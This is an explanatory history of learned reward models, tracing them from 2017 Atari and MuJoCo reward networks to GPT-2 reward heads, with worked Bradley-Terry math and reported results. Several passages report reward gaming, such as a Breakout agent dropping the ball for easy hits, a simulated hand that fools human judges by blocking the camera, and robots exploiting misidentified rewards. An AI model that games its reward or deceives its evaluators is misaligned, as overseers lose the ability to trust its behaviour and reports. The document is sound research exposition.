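# From reward networks trained from scratch to reward heads on pretrained language models

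## What is a learned reward, and why was it wanted?

A learned reward is a model that scores the behavior of an AI system. Developers fit it to human judgments because they cannot write the score as a formula, and then they train the system to score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017 and 2018 the reward models were small neural networks that started from random settings and learned only from people's judgments of short clips of Atari games and simulated robots. Since 2019 researchers have mostly built them from language models already trained at length on text. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that ChatGPT and Claude both depended heavily on RLHF.

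### Reinforcement learning and the missing formula

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts one step at a time: it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and puts out an action, such as a motor command. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, and in modern systems the policy is a neural network. A reward function attaches a number to each step, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the numbers add up to more. Written out, the algorithm looks for the policy π with the largest

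$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, r(s_h)\right]$$

where r(s_h) is the reward for the situation at step h, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the expectation averages over chance.

The formula takes r as given. That works for an Atari game, which already has a score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot cleaning a table. Anyone can look at two tables and point to the cleaner one, but the reward function has to be computed from the robot's sensor data. Suppose the designer gives one point for every object that disappears from the camera's view of the table. The robot can then get the full reward by sweeping the plates onto the floor or by turning the camera to the wall. The designer can add a penalty for broken plates, but that requires a way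 to detect them, and it doesn't stop the robot from turning the camera. Christiano and colleagues warned that simple approximations like this often produce behavior that scores well but that nobody wanted.

Before 2017, researchers had several ways of handling goals that people can recognize but cannot specify. These methods differed mostly in what they required of the person and of the designer.

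### Learning from demonstrations

One way around the missing formula is to infer the reward from watching someone do the job well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as finding the reward function that observed, optimal behavior maximizes. The main difficulty they identified is that the answer is not unique. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration, and many nontrivial reward functions fit too. Their heuristic was to choose, among the rewards that fit, the one that most sharply separates the demonstrated policy from worse ones.

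If the aim is only to copy a skill, the ambiguity may not matter much. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even if the algorithm never recovers that reward.

Inverse RL needs a competent demonstrator. For the table robot, somebody would have to steer the arm through the whole job, and there may be nobody who can do this for a machine with many joints and a body unlike a human's. In this period, the designer also had to choose a list of features, which are numbers computed from the raw situation, such as the speed of a car or whether it has just hit a pedestrian. The reward was a weighted sum of these features, and only the weights were learned from demonstrations.

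### Scoring the agent live

A person who cannot perform a task can often still tell good attempts from bad ones. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, used this ability to train agents with a system called TAMER. A trainer watched the agent on a screen and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program fitted a model that predicted the trainer's signal from the current state and action, and at every step the agent took the action with the highest predicted signal.

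TAMER treated the trainer's approval as a direct label on each move, whereas ordinary RL adds up predicted reward over the future. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already considers long-term consequences when judging a move, so the program doesn't need to plan. It still had to guess which actions the trainer was responding to. In Mountain Car, one of their two test tasks, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, much too fast for anyone to grade single actions, so the program spread each key press over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

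The other task was Tetris. Nine people trained agents, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average, when most of the competing algorithms had learned nothing. But most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the play further. The best automatic method eventually did far better, clearing more than 580,000 lines per game after 3,000 games of practice.

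TAMER needed a person to watch the agent and give feedback as it learned. Christiano and colleagues later pointed out that its tasks were ones an agent could learn fairly quickly, whereas an Atari agent may need thousands of hours of play. As in inverse RL, the model was a weighted sum of features that the designer supplied. Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that a move approved early in training earns nothing later. If that is true, a model of absolute scores has to fit a standard that keeps changing.

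### Ranking one attempt against another

Asking which of two attempts is better avoids some of that trouble. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed *APRIL* with swarm robotics in mind, where the desired behavior belongs to the whole swarm and an expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor show it what to do. In each round, the robot carries out a policy, and the expert provides one bit of information by saying whether the run was better or worse than the best one so far. The program then updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and picks a new policy to show.

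The estimate was again a weighted sum. The program described each run by a list **u** of the fractions of time the robot had spent in each of a set of sensor-and-motor states. It scored the run as **w** · **u**, choosing the weights **w** so that preferred runs scored higher by a margin. In *APRIL*, a clustering algorithm produced the states from the robot's own data stream, with no knowledge of the task, so Christiano and colleagues' later description of the features in this work as hand-coded is not quite right for that paper. The features were still crude, because time spent in each state describes a run poorly when the order of events matters.

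The method matched inverse RL after about 15 rankings on two simulated problems, Mountain Car and the dosing of a cancer drug. Inverse RL needed only two rounds on the drug problem and seven on Mountain Car, but it started with an expert demonstration. The Mountain Car result also depended heavily on the features. A run ended when the car reached the top, so no run's description included the top, and inverse RL had no feature to credit for success.

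Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had the expert judge shorter stretches of behavior. The expert compared two clips, often only ten steps long, that began from the same state, and chose the one closer to the desired behavior. The program inferred a target policy from these choices without learning a reward function. The designer had to provide features for the policy (for Mountain Car, powers and products of position and velocity) and a simulator that could start from any chosen state. On Mountain Car, 50 carefully selected pairs were as useful as more than 500 random ones.

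These numbers are encouraging, but both 2012 papers used programs as experts instead of people, and Wilson's program answered according to the same model of choice that the learner assumed. The experiments therefore showed that a few dozen comparisons can carry enough information to learn a small control task. They did not test how well the methods would work with a tired or inconsistent person.

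### From comparisons to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

Later reward models keep the comparisons and nearly always turn them into scores with a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Statisticians use paired comparisons wherever judges find it easier to choose between two items than to grade each one. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley named food technology, marketing research and sports as the main areas of application.

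Give each item i a positive strength p_i. The model sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). It is convenient to write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, because scores can then be any number, positive or negative. The rule becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Chess players know a close relative of this: the gap between two Elo ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

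Wilson and colleagues used the cumulative normal distribution instead of the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry rule, and the two curves look much alike. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the more notable arguments for the Bradley-Terry model and formalizes the most intuitive one, that it is the simplest model of pairwise comparisons under plausible constraints.

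To fit the scores, a developer needs a measure of how badly they predict what people chose. The standard one is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

If the reward model currently scores clip A of the table robot at 1.2 and clip B at 0.2, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person prefers A, and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the person prefers B. Training then adjusts the scores to lower the loss. The strength of the adjustment equals the probability that the model had assigned to the wrong answer, so a judgment for B moves the scores together with a strength of 0.73, while a judgment for A moves them apart with a strength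 of only 0.27. Over thousands of comparisons, these adjustments balance when the predicted probabilities match people's choices as closely as the model allows.

Adding 100 to both scores gives clip A 101.2 and clip B 100.2. The difference is still 1, so the probability and both losses don't change. In the first form of the formula, every term is multiplied by e¹⁰⁰, which cancels. No number of comparisons can therefore determine where zero is. The model learns that A is better than B and by how much, but not whether either clip is good.

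The RL algorithm, however, uses the raw reward. Suppose the agent can affect when a task ends. If every step carries an accidental bonus of 100, the agent earns the most reward by dragging the task out. With an accidental penalty of 100, it does best to end the task as fast as possible, whether or not it has dealt with the plates. Even when the length is fixed, a large offset can make training unstable. Developers therefore normalize rewards. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled theirs to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, since the comparisons had not determined the offset. For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the average score of the policy's own answers to the same question.

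Rescaling the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the predictions. If both scores double, to 2.4 and 0.4, the predicted preference for A rises from 0.73 to 0.88, so the size of the gap reflects how consistently people choose. But if the people in the data always pick the item with the higher score, the loss keeps falling as the scores spread further apart, and nothing in the data limits how large the gaps become.

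The model also assumes that one number per item is enough to represent a person's preferences. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, and the fitted model averages out the conflict. Lambert and colleagues list the idea that all preferences can be quantified and measured among the assumptions that RLHF inherited from older fields without settling the arguments about them.

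### Where the features come from

The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into probabilities, however the scores are produced. They could come from a weighted sum of ten features or from a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The rest of this account covers the history of that choice.

Training from scratch means starting with a network whose weights are random. A reward model trained this way has to learn everything from the comparisons, including what a plate looks like. Pretraining means training a network first on a large general dataset. During pretraining, a language model usually learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. No one has to label anything, because the text already shows which token comes next.

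A pretrained language model turns a passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes its prediction from that vector. To make a reward model, a developer keeps the network that produces the vector, called the backbone, and adds a small new layer, the reward head, that turns the vector into one number. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common form, in which the head takes the vector **h** at the last token of the text and computes a weighted sum, **w** · **h**, sometimes adding a constant. The constant drops out of every comparison, for the reason given above. Training on comparisons fits the head and usually also adjusts the backbone.

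That weighted sum has the same form as the **w** · **u** that Akrour and colleagues used to score robot runs in 2012, but the source of the features has changed. In most of the early work, designers wrote the features by hand. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had a deep network learn them from the comparisons, and in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues took them from a language model that had learned them by predicting text.

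## How did the first deep reward networks learn Atari and MuJoCo tasks?

Christiano and colleagues at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind applied the comparison method to deep RL, in which neural networks practice for hundreds or thousands of hours. They used the basic scheme of Akrour and colleagues and the short clips of Wilson and colleagues, but the scale was new. People could not watch that many hours of a game such as Pong, so they judged a small sample, and the reward model had to generalize to the play they did not see. Lambert treats their paper as the primary reference for RLHF and places it shortly after Deep Q-Networks (DQN), the DeepMind work whose agents had learned popular video games from scratch.

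The experiments covered seven Atari games and eight simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each task came with a reward function, which the experimenters hid from the agent and used to measure how well it did.

### Three processes running at once

The system consists of three processes that run in parallel, without waiting for one another.

The policy acts, and a standard RL algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues used A2C for Atari and TRPO for the MuJoCo robots. Both are policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Christiano and colleagues preferred these methods because they expected them to cope with a reward that keeps changing as new judgments arrive.

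A second process cuts pairs of clips out of the recorded behavior and shows them to a person. Each clip lasts 1.7 seconds (25 time steps) for Atari and 1.5 seconds for the robots. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system throws away pairs marked "can't tell".

The third process fits the reward model to the comparisons and sends the updated weights back to the first process. For Atari, it keeps only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new labels have enough influence on the model when the agent's behavior has changed.

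In the Atari runs, people first compared 500 pairs of clips from an agent that acted at random, and the experimenters fitted the reward model to these comparisons before the policy began to learn. Otherwise the policy might have settled into bad behavior by maximizing the scores of an untrained network. After that, the experimenters asked for comparisons at a rate proportional to 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000), where T is the number of frames played, so the rate had halved by frame five million.

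Wilson's paired clips started from the same state, but these generally started from different ones, because it is hard to set a complex simulator to an arbitrary state. One clip might therefore show an agent in an easy position and the other an agent in trouble. The contractors therefore had instructions to ignore how the agent had got there and pick the clip "in which better things happen".

### From a verdict on a clip to a reward at every step

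The RL algorithm needs a reward for each step, but the person judges 25 steps at a time. The reward model therefore scores every step separately, and the Bradley-Terry rule is applied to the sums:

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, and r̂ is the network's score for observation o and action a. Later steps count as much as earlier ones, on the assumption that the person doesn't care when in the clip something happens.

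A single comparison doesn't determine which step made the preferred clip better. Suppose every step of a 25-step Pong clip scores 0.02, for a total of 0.5. A second clip has the same scores except at one step, where the agent wins a point and the score is 1.02. Its total is 1.5, and the model predicts a preference for it with probability 0.73. A network that gave each step of the second clip 0.06 would reach the same total, prediction and loss. Only other comparisons can distinguish the two networks, by including clips that contain most of those steps but not the winning one. This is one reason the method needs hundreds or thousands of labels.

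People also press the wrong key. Under the plain Bradley-Terry rule, the chance of a "wrong" choice shrinks toward zero as the gap between two clips grows, but a slip of the finger is about as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, wrote the correction out as

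$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

and put P̂ₑ into the loss in place of P̂. Say the reward model gives clip A a 99% chance and the person picks B by mistake. The plain loss pushes the two scores with a strength of 0.99, nearly the maximum. With the correction, the strength drops to about 0.15, so one absurd label no longer drags the model far.

The reward was the average output of an ensemble of three networks. Each network was trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, and its output was normalized before averaging. The program also used the ensemble to select which pairs of clips to show a person. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, predicted the person's choice with each network, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the three predicted chances that the left clip wins are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, a person's answer should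 be more informative than if all three are 0.9.

The evidence for choosing clip pairs by ensemble disagreement is poor, though the rule is sensible in principle. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and found that it made some tasks worse than random selection did. Ibarz and colleagues saw no improvement over random pairs and dropped the ensemble, which had slowed down their updates. Matthew Rahtz's *learning from human preferences*, an independent code reproduction of the 2017 system, also did better with random clips in early trials. Rahtz suggested that the rule might select too many strange examples and too few common situations. He also left out the 10% correction and still trained agents on Pong and Enduro.

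### The two networks

For the robots, the reward model was a plain network with two hidden layers of 64 units. It computed one score from the numbers describing the robot's state and action. The network had about 4,300 weights, plus 64 for each input number.

The Atari network took the last four screens as input, each reduced to 84 by 84 gray pixels. It passed them through four convolutional layers with 16 filters each. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and records how strongly each one responds at each position, so a filter that responds to a ball can detect it anywhere on the screen. Next was a layer of 64 units, each connected to every output of the last convolutional layer, and the network then produced a single score.

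Christiano and colleagues did not report the size of this network, but it can be calculated from the layers if the convolutions are assumed to be unpadded, meaning that filters never extend past the edge of the image. The paper does not specify the padding. The stride is the number of pixels a filter moves at a time.

| Layer | Output size | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 filters, stride 3 | 26×26×16 | 3,152 |
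| 5×5 filters, stride 2 | 11×11×16 | 6,416 |
| 3×3 filters, stride 1 | 9×9×16 | 2,320 |
| 3×3 filters, stride 1 | 7×7×16 | 2,320 |
| 64 fully connected units | 64 | 50,240 |
| Score | 1 | 65 |
| Total | | 64,513 |

The first row, for example, is the count for 16 filters, each with 7 × 7 × 4 = 196 weights and one bias. The total is about 65,000 parameters. With padding, the images would shrink less, making the fully connected layer four times as large and raising the total to about 215,000.

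Even the smaller figure works out to more than ten adjustable numbers for every comparison in the largest human experiment. A network with that much freedom can memorize its labels, so the designers added safeguards. They held back 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, to test each network. They also penalized large weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In the Atari network, they applied dropout to the convolutional layers, switching off random parts of them during training.

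Atari games show the score on the screen, and a network could rely on it, so Christiano and colleagues blacked out that area. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) later showed in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that this concern was justified. They trained similar networks to predict the true game reward with the score visible, then blurred parts of the screen to see which mattered. The score display mattered most in the submarine game Seaquest. In Breakout, the ball mattered most, but only because the game updates the displayed score one step too late to be useful.

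The end of an episode also gives the agent information about the task. If the simulation stops whenever the robot falls over, the agent can learn that falling matters without being told. The experimenters therefore removed these stops from the robot tasks and hid the loss of a life from the Atari agents.

The robot version of the design is still in use. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *PrefMoE* that the most common reward model in preference-based RL is a small network that scores each state-action pair separately, although they and others now get better results from transformers that read the whole clip. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) followed the 2017 procedure, including its ensemble of three, for their MuJoCo tests with learned rewards.

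### Results on the robots and the games

On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons came close to an agent trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. The experimenters also tried synthetic labels, for which a program picked the clip that had earned more true reward. With 1,400 of these, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the learned reward was better shaped, giving credit to behavior that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent got useful signals earlier. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant, where they were clearly better. The contractors had been asked to prefer an upright Ant, which helped it learn.

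Each human-labeled curve is a single run, and for two of the eight robots one of the authors supplied the labels. The contractors followed a short written rule. For the one-legged Hopper, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's center moved further right, and to break ties by height. The true rewards were quadratic functions of the inputs, so a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks, according to the authors. The robot experiments therefore show that a network can recover a clear rule from 700 labels based on it, but not that it can learn a preference nobody can put into words.

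The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, training with synthetic labels matched or came close to true-reward training after 3,300 comparisons. On Seaquest and Q\*bert, it approached that level more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, it never reached that level but still improved a lot. Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels.

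The clearest failure with human labels was Q\*bert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes their colors. The agent never learned to finish the first level. Christiano and colleagues thought this might be because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system "failed to work at all" on Q\*bert and Breakout.

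In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than synthetic ones. The player scores by overtaking, and an agent that presses buttons at random almost never overtakes anyone, so the standard algorithm had no reward to learn from. Synthetic labels had the same problem. Human labelers rewarded any progress toward passing a car, and their agent beat the one trained on the game's own score. Ibarz and colleagues later got about 1,600 points with synthetic labels, where the 2017 system had scored zero, after replacing the policy-gradient algorithm with a version of DQN. BeamRider scores fell from about 10,000 to between 3,000 and 4,000 with the same change. Some of the variation between games therefore had more to do with the algorithm that trained the policy than with the reward model.

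### A backflip, and what it cost

The method is meant for tasks that have no known reward, and benchmarks with known rewards are a way to test it. With the same settings and about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, the Hopper robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. With 800 comparisons, the two-legged Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg, and with about 1,300, an Enduro car learned to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them.

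The agent practiced the backflip for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's 2017 announcement, *Learning from human preferences*. For comparison, the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height. This reward also produced a backflip, but a less elegant one.

These were demonstrations more than measurements, since the researchers gave the feedback themselves and the evidence is a set of videos. Still, the backflip is a better argument for learned rewards than the benchmark scores, because a person can recognize a good backflip at once but needs trial and error to write a formula for one.

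Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so each experiment with human labels needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while renting a machine with one graphics processor for a day cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon matter little, since computing already cost nearly as much as labeling.

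People saw only a small share of the agent's behavior. The abstract of the conference paper by Christiano and colleagues puts it at about 0.1%, while a later version gives less than 1%. The second figure is safer for the Atari runs, where 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips make 275,000 steps out of 50 million, or about 0.55%.

### Why clips, and why comparisons?

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested which parts of its design mattered by removing them one at a time and retraining with synthetic labels. On the robot tasks, single frames would have required far more comparisons than clips for the same result. Longer clips gave the model more information per comparison but less per frame. People also needed some time to understand what they were seeing in a clip of any length, and beyond that, their response time rose roughly in line with the clip's length. The paper used the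 shortest clips for which this initial time no longer dominated.

The experimenters also replaced comparisons with scores, training the network to predict each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because robot rewards vary greatly in size, which makes the exact total hard to predict. With comparisons, the network only has to predict which clip has the larger total. On Atari, the experimenters had already clipped the rewards, leaving little more than their sign, and neither method was consistently better.

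So the experiment supports using comparisons rather than scores for continuous control, and favors neither for Atari. The authors chose comparisons mainly because they had found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. This experiment could not test that reason, because a program supplied perfectly accurate scores.

The agents did much worse when all the labels came from the start of training. They sometimes learned bizarre behavior, such as extremely long rallies in Pong.

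### Adding demonstrations

Agents still could not learn some games because an agent that starts by acting randomly never produces clips worth comparing. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must make a long sequence of precise moves before scoring any points. If both clips show the agent falling off the same ledge, the reward model learns almost nothing from the label.

Ibarz and colleagues therefore began by training the agent to imitate an expert. They used nine Atari games, six from the earlier set and three that are hard to explore (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). A professional game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each. After imitating these recordings, the policy trained on a learned reward while up to 6,800 comparisons came in. In some runs, the program also generated labels automatically by pairing the agent's early clips with the expert's and marking the expert's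 as better. The reward network was the same as in 2017, but without the ensemble.

Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Combining demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in eight of the nine games (all except Private Eye) for at least some label budgets, in seven with about 1,000 comparisons, and in six in every condition, including the smallest budget. The abstract also gives the figure as seven, without specifying a condition.

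The table compares the scores of the learned-reward agents with the expert's average score and the score of the same RL algorithm trained on the true reward. These learned rewards were trained on 6,800 synthetic comparisons plus the free labels.

| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
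| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues reported superhuman play in two games, Pong and Enduro, but the expert was weak at both. The expert lost at Pong by eight points on average, and they called the expert's Enduro play relatively poor. In seven of the nine games, the agent trained on the true reward outperformed the agent trained on the learned reward. The comparison is uneven, because the first agent received the true reward at every step, while the second had labels for less than 1% of steps.

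### Comparing the learned reward with the true one

An agent can score badly because the reward model is wrong or because the policy failed to maximize the learned reward. To tell these apart, Ibarz and colleagues summed the learned and true rewards of trained agents over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, then plotted one sum against the other. If the two rewards agree up to a shift and a change of scale, the points lie on a straight line.

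With synthetic labels, the learned rewards mostly matched the true rewards, especially over longer stretches. The fit was weaker where the size of a reward mattered, because the label is the same whether a 10-point clip loses to an 11-point clip or a 100-point one. A person might label a close pair inconsistently, but the program that generates synthetic labels always picks the clip with the higher reward, so the model can learn the size of the difference only from comparisons with clips whose rewards fall in between. In Seaquest, bringing divers to the surface is worth much more than shooting fish, but the comparisons did not show how much more, so the agent never learned to surface.

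With human labels, the plots for Enduro also showed a good match between the learned reward and the game's. In Q\*bert, the human-trained model missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a clip, but these errors evened out over 1,000 steps. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the learned reward did not match the game's.

The labelers for Breakout and Pong understandably cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. A hit is often the only event in a 1.7-second clip, and the Breakout guide that Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors began with "hit the ball with the paddle". But under the resulting reward, an agent could get more reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

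In Montezuma's Revenge, the labelers marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying. This made the agent passive, and players have to risk death to make progress. Labeling errors, which people made in 5% to 10% of cases, added to the problem. When the experimenters added errors to synthetic labels at that rate, performance suffered little in most games but a lot in this one.

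The reward model was only partly at fault, because in all three games it had partly learned what the labelers rewarded, and they wanted something other than the game's score. People can also be fooled. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The team added thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

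### What could such a network learn from one game?

Each of these reward models started from random weights and was trained on a single task. The Atari network received four small gray images as input and, during training, a record of which clips had been preferred. From these it had to learn to recognize a moving dot as a ball and that the ball was relevant to the reward. Ibarz and colleagues pointed out that the reward model and the policy each had to learn visual features from scratch, but their attempts to reuse pretrained image layers or share weights between the two networks helped little or made training unstable.

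Rahtz asked whether the networks had learned anything general. In the Enduro task of staying level with other cars, the labeled clips covered nearly every position a car could take on the track, so a network could have done well by memorizing examples. There is some evidence for this. Christiano and colleagues noticed that their Enduro agent had trouble when the background changed, and Rahtz put a time limit on the game so that the weather would stay the same. A network trained only on clips of this game has to learn from labeled clips with snow that a car in the snow is still a car, which is obvious to a person.

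A reward network can also fit its data well and still learn the wrong thing. Michaud and colleagues trained one on a small grid where an agent earns a point by covering a goal square. The network appeared to work, but when they erased the goal from the image by hand, it returned nearly the full reward. It had learned to give a point whenever no goal was visible, which in the training data happened only when the agent was standing on the goal.

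In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found the same kind of error with comparisons. They used 52,326 synthetic comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, far more than any of the 2017 experiments. On the Reacher task, where an arm should touch a target, the reward model predicted 96.6% of unseen comparisons correctly. The policy trained on it spun the arm in circles and succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. In a feeding task, the model had learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, because nearly every example approached from the front. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. All the labels in these experiments were made before policy training, so nobody could mark the spinning arm as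 bad. More labels of the same kind would not have helped much either, because the examples rarely distinguished the right rule from the wrong one.

People bring a lot of outside knowledge to such cases. They know, for example, that food goes in the mouth. The contractors in 2017 could use such knowledge because they were given a sentence or two of English about each task and, for Atari, five minutes of practice. None of that text went into the reward model. For each new game, the experimenters started again with new random weights and collected several thousand more comparisons.

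## How was the reward model first built on GPT-2?

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI moved the method from games to written text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from that year, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage of fiction, one cheerfully and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from Reddit. For each task, the reward model was another copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that produced a score.

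The team combined two earlier lines of work, which already provided most of the parts they needed. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei had worked on the 2017 reward models, and Alec Radford was the first author of the papers on pretraining that led to GPT-2.

### What the design borrowed

Ziegler's team took the method of asking labelers for comparisons from Christiano and colleagues. They had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information per answer. But two good labelers often used the scale differently, and if most scores were 7 or 8, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The ratings also drifted during training as labelers got used to the policy's new output. Knox and Stone had suspected the same drift in their trainers' feedback ten years earlier.

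The team's one change to the comparisons was to have the labeler pick the best of four texts instead of the better of two. A labeler must read an article before judging summaries of it, so comparing four candidates yields more information from each reading.

The reward model's layout came from the first GPT. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. The transformer computes a vector for each token from that token and all the ones before it. For each new task, they added one linear layer on top of the last token's vector and trained the whole network on labeled examples. This beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 language tasks.

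Their method for multiple-choice questions was especially close to what a reward model needs. For each candidate answer, they joined the passage, the question and the answer into a single text. The network scored each text separately, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities over the candidates. If the label records which answer a person liked best, instead of which is correct, the same setup is a reward model for best-of-four choices.

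The KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from the starting model's output distribution, had been used earlier in music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs and found that 63% of the notes it produced belonged to stretches of excessive repetition. They then trained it by RL on hand-written rules of music theory, using a frozen copy of the original network to keep it close to real songs. The repetition nearly disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies. Confusingly, they named the frozen copy the "Reward RNN", although it was the pretrained network and had not been trained on human judgments.

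Some of the same researchers applied this penalty to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019). They computed rewards from how people reacted in conversation, such as the sentiment of their replies and how long they kept chatting. They argued that asking people to record their preferences by pressing a button does not scale. Ziegler's team adopted the penalty but still asked people to choose which text they preferred.

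### From GPT-2 to a score

The version of GPT-2 that they used has 774 million parameters in 36 layers. It splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, and for each token the last layer puts out a vector of 1,280 numbers. The reward head turns the vector at the last token into a score, using weights **w** and a constant c:

$$r(x, y) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}(x, y) + c$$

Here x is the prompt and y is the continuation or summary. The network takes the two joined as a single input, so the score can depend on whether a summary fits its article.

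*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Hugging Face's reproduction based on OpenAI's released code, gives details that the paper left out. The code computes a score at every token but keeps only the last one, which makes sense because only the last token's vector reflects the whole text. Each finished text therefore gets a single score, whereas the Atari network's scores were summed over steps.

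The backbone starts with GPT-2's weights. The head starts with c at zero and small random weights, whose standard deviation is about 1/√1281, or 0.028. Before training, the ranking is therefore arbitrary, but the head's input vector already contains the information GPT-2 extracts from the text.

The program then normalizes the reward model's scores. It scores texts written by the untuned GPT-2, then rescales and shifts the scores so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the raw scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, it multiplies every score by 0.5 and subtracts 1.5. A text with a raw score of 7 then gets 2, two standard deviations above the average for GPT-2's output. Hugging Face found that the code does this both before and after training on human labels. Normalization sets the zero point, which comparisons don't determine. It also sets the scale, which matters because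 the KL penalty is subtracted from the reward. If the scores doubled, the same penalty would restrain the policy only half as much.

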